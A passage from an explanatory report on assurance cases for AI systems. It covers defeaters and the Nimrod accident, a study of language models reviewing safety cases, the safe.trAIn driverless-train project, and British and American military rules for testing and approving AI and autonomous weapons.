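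The patterns were tried on SimLingo, a research system that drives in simulation. They do not yet cover ambiguous wording or instructions designed to deceive the car. A list of nine situations is also a weak basis for a claim about every dangerous instruction, since the car can be given one in a situation that is not on the list.

Assurance cases are harder to make for general-purpose AI models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company using someone else's model may not control when it changes. After a change, the existing safety case may describe a version that is no longer in use. The paper offers patterns for four recurring problems: abilities discovered during evaluation, tasks with no agreed right answer, frequent updates,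 and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

For tasks with no agreed right answer, the developer argues that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. This resembles the railway principle of matching the existing system, but Lee and colleagues note that the existing system may never have been certified. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so the patterns have yet to be tried on a system whose failure could kill people.

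### Objections and replies

The procedure that Yu and colleagues propose for driving systems ends with finding a suitable piece of evidence for each of the lowest claims. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, warned in 2011 that this approach encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

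The main reply is to make the search for objections part of the case. A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, such as "the detector misses 10% of stop signs at dusk". An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the reasoning behind it, such as "an average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds 95% of signs". GSN now has symbols for both.

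Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby put defeaters at the centre of Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing assurance cases that they have developed since 2020. Authors look for defeaters as they write, and record each one with their answer to it. The case is good enough when no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts always remain, so the authors must list them and say why they are acceptable.

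If the SMIRK team had worked this way, "the anomaly detector may reject people in unfamiliar clothes" would have been an obvious defeater to record. But a team can also game an audit by raising only the objections it knows how to answer, a danger that *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) mentions. The paper reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, what prompted it, where it applies and what risk remains after the answer. Gohar and colleagues have tried the resulting form on two systems but have left tests with users for later, so it is unknown whether the form helps teams find more flaws.

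A safety case can also be written to please the customer. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer.

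Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the safety case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment and renamed "risk cases" so that readers would expect to find risks in them. Reviewers may also be only partly independent. SMIRK's verification engineers had not developed the model, but their employer belonged to the same project. For a real product, the reviewer should have nothing to lose by rejecting the case and enough time to read the evidence.

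An assurance case can take a long time to read. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites a safety case for air traffic control that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Competent assessors can also read the same case and disagree. One assessor might accept SMIRK's 25 scenarios because the car always braked, while another would fail the two in which it hit someone. The GSN standard divides a review into four steps to reduce such differences. The reviewer confirms that they understand the argument, checks its structure, checks that it is complete and clear, and finally challenges its reasoning. This helps assessors find the point they disagree about, though it will not make them agree. In SMIRK, that point would be whether starting to brake is a good enough definition of safety, which the authority can then decide.

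A single number for confidence in the whole case would make decisions easier, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Suppose the top claim depends on ten others, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. If the doubts all have the same cause, such as an unrepresentative data set, confidence is 95%. In the worst case, where no two claims can be false together, it is 50%. An author could also raise the 60% figure by merging some claims, without making the system any safer.

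Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for quantifying confidence in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. The two found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confidence cannot be reduced to one number. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first ask whether the reasoning is sound and whether each piece of evidence is strong enough, and use probabilities only as a supplement. This approach seems right, although somebody still has to judge what "strong enough" means. Numbers are easier to justify when they describe a measurement, such as a miss rate over independent tests.

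### Language models as reviewers

Language models could do some of the reading. In a 2025 study, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, two for driving systems, one for a drug pump and one for a messaging server. The models reviewed each case against each of the four steps of the GSN standard, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

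One of the researchers then rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. Average scores for informativeness ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 with a plain request and improved to between 1.1 and 2.05 with step-by-step instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. In the drug-pump case, for example, its review pointed out that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of an overdose.

The models were much less reliable as judges of quality. They also scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but their agreement was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between −0.16 and 0.15, even though the models' average scores looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75. All four models sometimes invented things, such as parts of the argument that did not exist, and they overlooked duplicate labels they had been told to list. Yu and colleagues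 conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a language model can do now. The study's design is a more lasting problem. The cases had between 24 and 76 elements, far fewer than a 500-page safety case would have, and there was no agreed list of their flaws. The ratings therefore show how useful one reader found the reviews, but not how many real flaws the models missed. Researchers could measure that by planting known flaws in a sound case and counting how many the model finds. They would also need to include cases written by a language model, since developers have begun to generate safety cases that way and a similar model reviewing them may miss the mistakes the first one made.

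## A safety case for a driverless regional train

From January 2022 to March 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for a regional train that uses neural networks to monitor the track. Project members have published the method, its gaps and the assessors' opinions, so outsiders can follow the attempt from the first requirement to the assessment.

### Why metros came first

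Railways describe automation by grade of automation (GoA), a scale from the urban rail standard IEC 62290-1:

| Grade | What the system does | Who watches the track ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Nothing | Driver | Trams driven on sight |
| GoA 1 | Enforces signals and speed limits | Driver | Most main-line trains |
| GoA 2 | Also drives and stops the train | Driver, still in the cab | Some Hamburg suburban trains |
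| GoA 3 | Runs without a driver, with an attendant on board | Nobody on a closed track, otherwise sensors | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA 4 | Runs with no staff on board | Nobody on a closed track, otherwise sensors | Paris Metro line 14 |

Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, long before neural networks could recognise a person in an image. Tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors keep people and objects off a metro's track, so the train hardly needs to detect them. A regional line has level crossings, open platforms and trees beside the track, and fencing the whole line would be very expensive.

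German operating rules require the driver to watch the line, signals, level crossings and overhead wire for irregularities that could endanger the train. On an open line, a train at GoA 3 or 4 has to take over this task. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the train maker Siemens Mobility, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß consider conventional automation inadequate for it.

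### What the railway standards say about learned components

EN 50126 covers the safety of a whole railway system, from the first hazard analysis to operation, but not how to develop or assure a machine-learning model. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, concludes that the standard still applies unchanged at the level of the whole train. For example, the requirement to stop before hitting a person is the same whether a driver or a neural network has to detect the person.

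EN 50716, the software standard, is stricter. It lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for every safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and recommends neither for nor against them in less critical software. It explains that the field is still developing and has no generally accepted good practice.

A developer may still use a method rated "not recommended" if they justify it for the particular application. But Röhrig points out that the developer would also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements, such as those for particular activities and documents. As with IEC 61508, the developer must show that the chosen measures are effective enough. In Röhrig's view, the standard has made the industry more wary of machine learning.

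The project took the structure of its safety case from a third standard, EN 50129. The standard's technical safety report has one section showing that the system works correctly and another on the effects of faults. A neural network's failure to detect a person fits neither section well, because the network has not worked correctly but nothing has broken. The project therefore added a "section 2½" for such uncertainties, and especially for dangerous errors that testers had found but developers could not remove, since retraining a network to correct one error can cause others.

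### The project and its obstacle detector

RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies* gives the budget as €23 million, with a subsidy from the German government. Siemens led the project. Its partners included the Fraunhofer research institutes, two universities, several software companies, two standards organisations and the inspection companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD.

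The partners used a prototype detector to work out how a safety case could be made, without aiming for a finished product or a complete safety case. The detector had to find people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the passengers. It was meant to detect obstacles up to 600 metres ahead and, to match a human driver, miss no more than 1% of them. According to the earlier braking calculation, a train travelling at 100 km/h can just stop within 600 metres on dry rails, but not on slippery ones.

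The developers also had to replace the driver's common sense with explicit rules. They divided the space ahead of the train into three zones. The system only monitors objects in the outer zone, prepares to respond to those in the warning zone, and reacts immediately to anything in the danger zone around the train's path. The railway operator is to list which objects the train must react to and which it may ignore.

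Meller and colleagues describe how the detector turns sensor data into a decision:

1. Cameras and laser scanners record the scene. One neural network marks the track in the camera image, and others look for people and large obstacles.
2. Fusion software merges the measurements into a single model of the surroundings, and follows each object over time so that its estimated position and type become more certain.
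3. The system compares the objects with the track and the three zones, then decides whether the train must react.
4. Monitors check the results along the way, for instance whether an object's position changes in a plausible way from one moment to the next.

The fusion software could accept an object that any one sensor reports, which reduces misses but adds false alarms, or require several sensors to agree. If two sensors each miss 10% of people independently, requiring both to agree raises the miss rate to 19%. The developers combined the two rules to balance safety against needless stops. The design also called for dissimilar channels, with and without AI, but according to Röhrig the project considered these and did not implement them.

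Test runs on a working railway are difficult and expensive, so the project built a virtual test field. This was mainly an automatic system that loaded real and computer-generated sensor data, ran the detector on them, calculated the scores and sent the results to the software that held the safety case. Siemens Mobility recorded the real data on a freight railway's site in Berlin, driving a test vehicle towards dummy people and cars. These data arrived late, which delayed the assessment and was one reason for extending the project by three months.

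### From a safety concern to a test

The project's method starts with a list of 22 AI safety concerns, which are weaknesses specific to AI that could make a system less safe. Examples are inaccurate labels and poor performance in unusual conditions. The concerns come mainly from published research. Engineers use the list somewhat like a checklist of known hazards and can add to it, because nobody claims it is complete. AMLAS, the assurance method from York, also follows a model's life cycle but does not start from a list of known weaknesses.

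Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, apply the method to the network that marks the track. This is how they deal with one concern, lack of robustness:

1. **Check that the concern applies.** It does, because dust on the lens or bad weather changes the image, and the network must still find the track.
2. **Break it into goals.** The team should be able to argue that deliberate attacks are not relevant. The network should cope with six kinds of natural disturbance: sensor noise, poor light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. A search for further weaknesses should find none.
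3. **Write verifiable requirements.** Each must have a yes-or-no answer. Experts in safety, AI and railways must approve the argument about attacks. For each disturbance, the network's score on a set of disturbed images must reach a threshold chosen in advance. It must also reach a threshold on images from the search for further weaknesses.
4. **Gather the evidence.** During the modelling phase, engineers alter real images, for example by changing their brightness and contrast, and measure the score. If it is too low, they improve the model and test again. The results go into the safety case.

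The score is the same overlap measure as for the runway detector and is a poor measure of range. On a straight, level line, the image area of the track beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the nearest visible track is 20 metres away, everything beyond 400 metres makes up only 1/400 of the track in the image. A network that misses all of that distant track in light fog but marks the rest perfectly would still score 0.9975. It would pass almost any threshold, although the system could no longer detect whether a person 500 metres away was on the train's track.

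The team could solve this by setting a separate threshold for each range of distances. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds as symbols and want safety, AI and railway experts to choose them together. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear.

The robustness evidence also raises another concern on the list, because images with artificial rain are partly synthetic. The test is informative only if artificial rain affects the network as real rain does. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs its own justification, and the project could not provide a satisfactory one for synthetic data in general.

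The project's risk analysis judged it very unlikely that anyone would design images to deceive the train, and the researchers also doubt that testing for such attacks would help much. This reasoning may be sound for a regional railway, where a saboteur has simpler methods, but it would not be for a military vehicle.

### What happened to the 22 concerns

The project assigned each concern to the phases of development or operation in which engineers could deal with it. It also built software to repeat the tests and update the safety case whenever a model changed, and tried this on two components. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report the outcome, summarised here:

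| Concerns | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, poor division of the data | Measurements on the data sets | Known methods can address them |
| Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance and robustness tests, explanations of outputs | Known methods can address them |
| Poorly planned performance requirements, weak documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design | Reviews and records | Known methods can address them |
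| Inadequate operational design domain, too little transparency | A defined process for the domain, records and a user manual | Known methods can address them |
| Hardware problems, integration problems, problems with operational data | Tests on the target computer, established software practice, field trials | Known methods can address them |
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Comparison of the two | Not demonstrated: no sufficient method |
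| Unreliability in corner cases | Tests on rare cases, detection of unfamiliar inputs | Not demonstrated: no sufficient method |
| Uncertainty | Analysis in development, monitoring in service | Not demonstrated: the project did not address it |
| Data drift | Monitoring in service | Not demonstrated: methods exist, but the project did not try them |
| Concept drift | None | Judged irrelevant |

The first five rows contain 17 of the 22 concerns, but "can address" means only that a suitable method exists, not that the prototype passed. For example, a review can show that experts approved a model's design, but not that the model finds people.

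Synthetic data matter because real near-collisions are rare and nobody can stage them with living people. Schnitzer and colleagues propose two comparisons. The network should score about equally well on real and synthetic images, and its neurons should respond to both in similar ways. Equal scores alone are not enough, because a detector might find 95% of the people in each set but miss real people in dark coats and synthetic people at long range. The synthetic tests would then not reveal that it misses people in dark coats. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, no published work had sufficiently demonstrated that there was no gap between real and synthetic images, and the project did not demonstrate this either.

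To handle corner cases, engineers would need a way to find unusual situations within the operational design domain and a runtime monitor that reliably recognises scenes unlike the training data. Meller and colleagues describe how hard it is to distinguish an unfamiliar object from the background, which changes constantly as a train moves through the countryside.

The published accounts seem to disagree about whether the project addressed uncertainty. Zeller and Schnitzer say it did not, while Meller and colleagues call handling uncertainty a core principle of the architecture. Both can be right if the software calculated its confidence but nobody showed that the calculation was reliable. A detector that reports 99% confidence should be wrong in about one of every 100 such reports, and testers can check this only by collecting many such reports.

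Data drift is a change in the sensor data after the system enters service, caused, for example, by new trackside equipment or an ageing camera. The project had little opportunity to study it because no train was in service. Concept drift is a change in the correct output for the same input. The project dismissed it, arguing that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This argument is convincing for people, but less so for other objects if the operator can change which ones the train may ignore.

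Even a perfect result for all 22 concerns would not show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of obstacles. Schnitzer and colleagues say that their method does not estimate the probability of harm. The project therefore also needed direct measurements, such as 299 representative encounters without a miss, the number calculated earlier.

### The assessors' verdict

Testers measured recall, on which the 1% target is based, and precision, the share of the detector's reports that were correct, but the final report by Meller and colleagues gives no values for either. Two of the inspection companies published judgements instead. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the detector did not yet meet its functional requirements, in particular the 600-metre range. Röhrig reports that the detector's performance in early tests was insufficient for its intended use.

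Röhrig also found the safety case unconvincing in many respects, including its choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds. Another weakness was its use of heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, because people can interpret the same map differently. Röhrig doubted that the tests were numerous and representative enough to predict the error rate in service. It was not even clear whether the combined detector worked better than its separate parts.

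Neither company could assess the software tools, because the project had not examined whether they were fit for purpose. TÜV NORD considers this examination more important for machine learning than for conventional software. A programmer can read the code for a braking rule and notice a mistake, but a fault in a training program may only make the network slightly worse at finding people in the dark.

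Siemens Mobility's account of the assessment is milder. Meller and colleagues write that the assessors found the general approach plausible and understandable, with reservations because the system was a prototype. Their report does not mention that the detector's performance was insufficient. The assessors did call the method promising in principle, but they also said that developers would have to apply it more completely and thoroughly, above all in showing that each measure works as claimed.

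The inspection companies were partners in the project, so they were not fully independent. TÜV Rheinland also led the work on what the safety case should contain before it assessed the example. Because the companies had some reason to judge the result favourably, their criticism is more believable than their praise of the method. Nobody has yet used the method to obtain an approval.

When assessors review conventional systems, they mostly check whether the developer followed the rules. For the neural networks, they had to judge an argument specific to this case, so the result depended more on their expertise. Röhrig expects such case-by-case arguments to remain necessary and doubts that others could easily reuse this one for a different application.

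The project's most immediately usable results are two published specifications. One defines terms for AI in railways. The other describes how to define the operational design domain of an AI system in rail transport, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association. Europe's Rail has also accepted the detector's general architecture as a reference for its own work.

### Other projects and trains on open track

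A French programme on autonomous trains at the research institute Railenium developed a method with three levels: the whole train, the perception system and the machine-learning software. Engineers can use these levels to trace a hazard, such as hitting a person, down to what the software must detect. The German list of concerns is most detailed at the software level. The two approaches could complement each other, since a list of AI weaknesses does not show which could lead to a collision.

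Two German projects closer to practical operation have avoided the problem. ARTE is studying GoA 3 on a line in Lower Saxony and relies mainly on conventional, deterministic technology for safety functions. AutomatedTrain, in which Siemens Mobility also takes part, is working on driverless trips between stations and the sidings where trains wait. Meller and colleagues report that AutomatedTrain uses no AI for obstacle detection. This suggests that even Siemens Mobility, with its experience of safe.trAIn, sees an easier route to approval without learned components, at least for these short trips.

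Some driverless trains already run outside closed metro systems. The mining company Rio Tinto has run unattended iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2018. They use the company's own track in a remote region. A loaded train is more than two kilometres long and needs such a long distance to stop that even a driver could seldom avoid hitting an obstacle. The trains' safety record is therefore little evidence of how safe a driverless regional train would be among villages and level crossings.

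In Hamburg, automated suburban trains have carried passengers since 2021 with a driver in the cab, and the railway has shown that a train can turn round at a terminus with nobody on board. In the Czech Republic, the signalling company AŽD has tested a self-driving railcar that scans for obstacles on a rural branch line, with a driver supervising. Neither example shows that the technology can replace a driver watching the track on a passenger train. In September 2025, Röhrig knew of no obstacle-detection system that had completely taken over that task.

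## How armed forces test and approve AI

Armed forces mostly approve their own equipment, so the ministry that wants a system also judges the evidence for it, whereas an outside authority decides whether a driverless train may carry passengers. Much of the military evidence comes from test and evaluation, in which testers try a system under controlled and then realistic conditions and judge the results. Britain and the United States have both published their rules. The British rules cover most military uses of AI and require a level of approval that depends on the risk. The main American rules cover only weapons, and the level of approval depends largely on what a weapon can do without its operator.

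### What JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images and to language models that help personnel departments, but not to search engines or low-risk office tools. The ministry keeps no list of permitted systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, not on which task it performs.

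A project team has to:

1. Take legal advice and assess the ethical risks at the outset, and reassess them if the project changes materially. The assessment covers the effects on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, bias and harm, and reliability.
2. Analyse the hazards that AI introduces, and define the operating context and performance targets.
3. Prepare separate data for training, for tests during development and for verification by a separate team, and record where the data came from.
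4. Show that the system works across its operational design domain, including the edges, and that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside it.
5. Monitor the system in service, and after each update test its old behaviour as well as the new.

Most of this resembles civil learning assurance. The chain of approval is more distinctive, because the ethical risk rating determines who must sign:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
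|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Each of these organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure every AI project has suitable assurance. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that others can audit.

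The rating's weakness is that it measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every control works as intended. For example, a drone's detector might sometimes mistake civilian cars for military vehicles, so an operator must confirm each target. The team might rate the risk as severe without the operator but moderate with one, and the project would then never reach the second permanent secretary. An operator with ten seconds and a blurred image may not catch the detector's mistakes, but the most senior officials would not be asked about that risk. The ministry singles out AI that applies force for special attention, but whether a team must refer such a project to the ministry's AI policy unit also depends on the risk rating.

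JSP 936 is also hard to apply. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. In November 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs. The ministry accepts that developers of learned components often cannot trace requirements through to implementation. They must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirements, but the document does not prescribe how.

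The document also gives no scale for how much evidence is enough. It requires confidence "commensurate" with the reliance users place on the system. One team might offer 300 representative trials without a failure and another 3,000 for the same function, and both could claim to comply. By the 3/p rule, the first result supports a failure rate below 1% and the second a rate below 0.1%. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a document that covers both weapons and personnel software, but it leaves the hardest judgements to each organisation. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk, but they must not use AI if the risk is too great.

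Under JSP 936, a team that buys a civilian product must identify the "military delta", meaning the differences between the conditions the product was designed for and those of military use. The team must also test the AI under the conditions that differ. A search-and-rescue drone, for example, may have learned to find people who wave and wear bright jackets. Soldiers who are hiding look quite different, so the drone's civilian test results would be a poor guide to how often it finds them.

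### The military aviation notice

AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features also comes under the Military Aviation Authority, the ministry's own air safety regulator. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice the authority issued on 10 October 2025, gives guidance on such systems. For a certified aircraft, the developer raises a military certification review item, much like EASA's civil one, and agrees with the authority how to assure the AI. The notice refers developers to EASA's guidance, the AMLAS method and the draft standard from EUROCAE and SAE International. Military applicants therefore depend partly on the same unfinished material as civil ones.

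The authority recommends that early projects train their models on large, high-quality data sets, typically with labelled examples, and then keep the models fixed. It also wants designers to reduce reliance on the AI, for instance by adding monitors built with traditional techniques. The X-62A's machine-learned pilots flew inside an older safety layer of this kind.

A learned controller might set an engine's fuel flow to save fuel, while a conventional limiter keeps the engine's temperature and speed below their maximum. The limiter prevents a bad output from overheating the engine, so the developer can concentrate the strictest evidence on the limiter. But the controller could still give too little thrust during take-off, so the limiter also needs a lower bound, and engineers have to know when to apply it. The authority regards such measures as more than good practice because, without them,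 it says nobody can yet prescribe how to resolve the differences between AI and conventional software in low-level requirements and their verification.

The safety case must also show how uncertain any risk figure is. If a component fails in three of 3,000 trials, its measured failure rate is 0.1%, but a component with a true rate of 0.26% would fail three times or fewer in 5% of such tests. A safety case that quotes only the measured rate omits that possibility. Both figures assume the trials were representative, so the developer has to discuss separately the chance that they were not.

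Adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour in use, would bring "significant certification challenges". An adaptive flight controller could help after battle damage by relearning how the aircraft responds with part of a wing missing. However, testers would have examined the controller as it was before the damage, not the many versions it might become. For drones that do not need full certification, the authority suggests that safety nets, manual overrides, "kill" switches or operating restrictions may make up for missing evidence. For example, flying only over an empty sea range would reduce the danger to people, but would not make the controller more predictable.

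Where no suitable standard exists, developers still have to gather evidence from trials and analysis, then watch for counter-evidence once the system is in service. The authority warns that nobody can test an AI system in every foreseeable condition and that testing cannot replace sound development. Like JSP 936, the notice gives no numerical threshold, so each developer has to negotiate one.

### Who approves an American weapon

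Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first American policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular formation of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

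Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, however the department buys them. Testers must consider adversaries who adapt, look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. The weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or request input from the operator.

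Software changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. A drone with ten operating states, such as searching, tracking and returning to base, can have up to 90 different moves from one state to another. An eleventh state adds up to 20 more, some of which could be dangerous, such as going straight from a lost radio link to an attack. Changing the permitted moves may therefore require new operational tests of the whole system.

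Live firings are too expensive to supply much statistical evidence. Thirty representative firings without an unintended engagement would show only that the rate of such engagements is below about 10%. Testers therefore rely heavily on simulation, which needs its own validation.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding:

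| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Training, procedures and controls have shown that they can |
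| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that developers can correct faults quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target beforehand. Supporters can argue that this suits weapons that must react faster than people can. Testers have no measurable definition of "appropriate", so the three officials have to decide what it means for each weapon.

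Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming objects when there is little time to react. The exemption is understandable, but such defences can kill the wrong people. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles and shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. Operators were supervising the batteries but had little time to question the system's classifications. A similar system that fired by itself under supervision could now qualify for the exemption, although it would still need testing.

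In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review by three officials, but not the testing requirements, which are in a separate section of the directive. However, the directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate, so an urgent programme could meet the testing requirements with much less evidence than an ordinary one.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons under review. Some secrecy is necessary because a list of a weapon's test failures would help an enemy. But without even the number of approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot check whether officials ever reject a weapon.

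### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Citing the Washington Post, Xinhua's 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 text was then still the latest public version, and people outside the government did not know what the revision would change.

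Small Wars Journal (2026) lists reliability, robustness and control among the memorandum's aims, and *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions a duty to test systems for security and reliability. A yearly review could help, because AI has changed a great deal since January 2023, but it also creates a problem for long programmes. A weapon that takes four years to develop could face four sets of rules, and its developers would need to know which tests still count.

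Some analysts want clearer definitions of "autonomous weapons". In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them because people cannot agree on what the term means. The definitions determine which weapons need senior review.

American diplomats have meanwhile opposed similar requirements abroad. At United Nations talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats had several provisions removed from a draft text on autonomous weapons, according to the same Washington Post report. These would have required systems to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. In November governments agreed to start developing international rules but did not decide whether these will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat. The September changes give critics a reason to read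 the Pentagon's revision of its own directive closely, though they do not prove that it will drop such requirements.

### The case for speed and the case for scrutiny

Pentagon leaders argue that slow approval is dangerous too. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the new command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons.

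Delaying a system for more testing can also do harm. Suppose a new interceptor would stop six drone attacks a month that now get through to a base. Six more months of testing would let 36 attacks succeed. Suppose also that the interceptor has a one in ten chance of a flaw that makes it fire at a friendly aircraft about once a month. Using it during those six months would then lead to an average of 0.6 such shots. A commander might accept that risk at a remote outpost but not beside a busy airport. This reasoning is weakest in its one in ten estimate, which would have to come largely from tests. The commander could also use the interceptor early under tight restrictions, such as firing only at slow objects at low altitude, while testing continues.

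Independent testers could supply that estimate, but the Pentagon has cut their office. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to have realistic tests judged by people outside the armed services and their development programmes. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and directs how data is collected and changed systems are retested. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 46 staff, about half its previous number. He called some of its functions redundant and not required by law, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

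The cut may not reduce the number of tests, because the armed services run most of them, but it leaves fewer people to question the results. Assessors can report problems that a developer leaves out. The railway assessors on safe.trAIn found the detector's performance insufficient, but the developer's own final report did not mention this. A service that has promised a weapon to its commanders has a similar reason to play down weak results.

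Critics worry that the revised directive will go further in the same direction. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' judgement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, calls for safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal 2027 in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

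Congress has started work on some safeguards. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version of the defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also reports that a committee approved such rules. In late October, Congress was still considering the safeguards, according to Price (2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

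A law would be more durable than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive on its own. But a law on human authority would not by itself settle how much testing a weapon needs. The Patriot crews had authority over their weapons but lacked reliable information and the time to check it, both of which testers can measure.

### Deception and poisoned data

In a civil safety assessment, most failures come from faults, mistakes or bad luck. Directive 3000.09 also counts jamming, decoys, false signals and infiltration of the supply chain as causes of failure, so a weapon that an enemy deceives has failed even if it worked perfectly until then.

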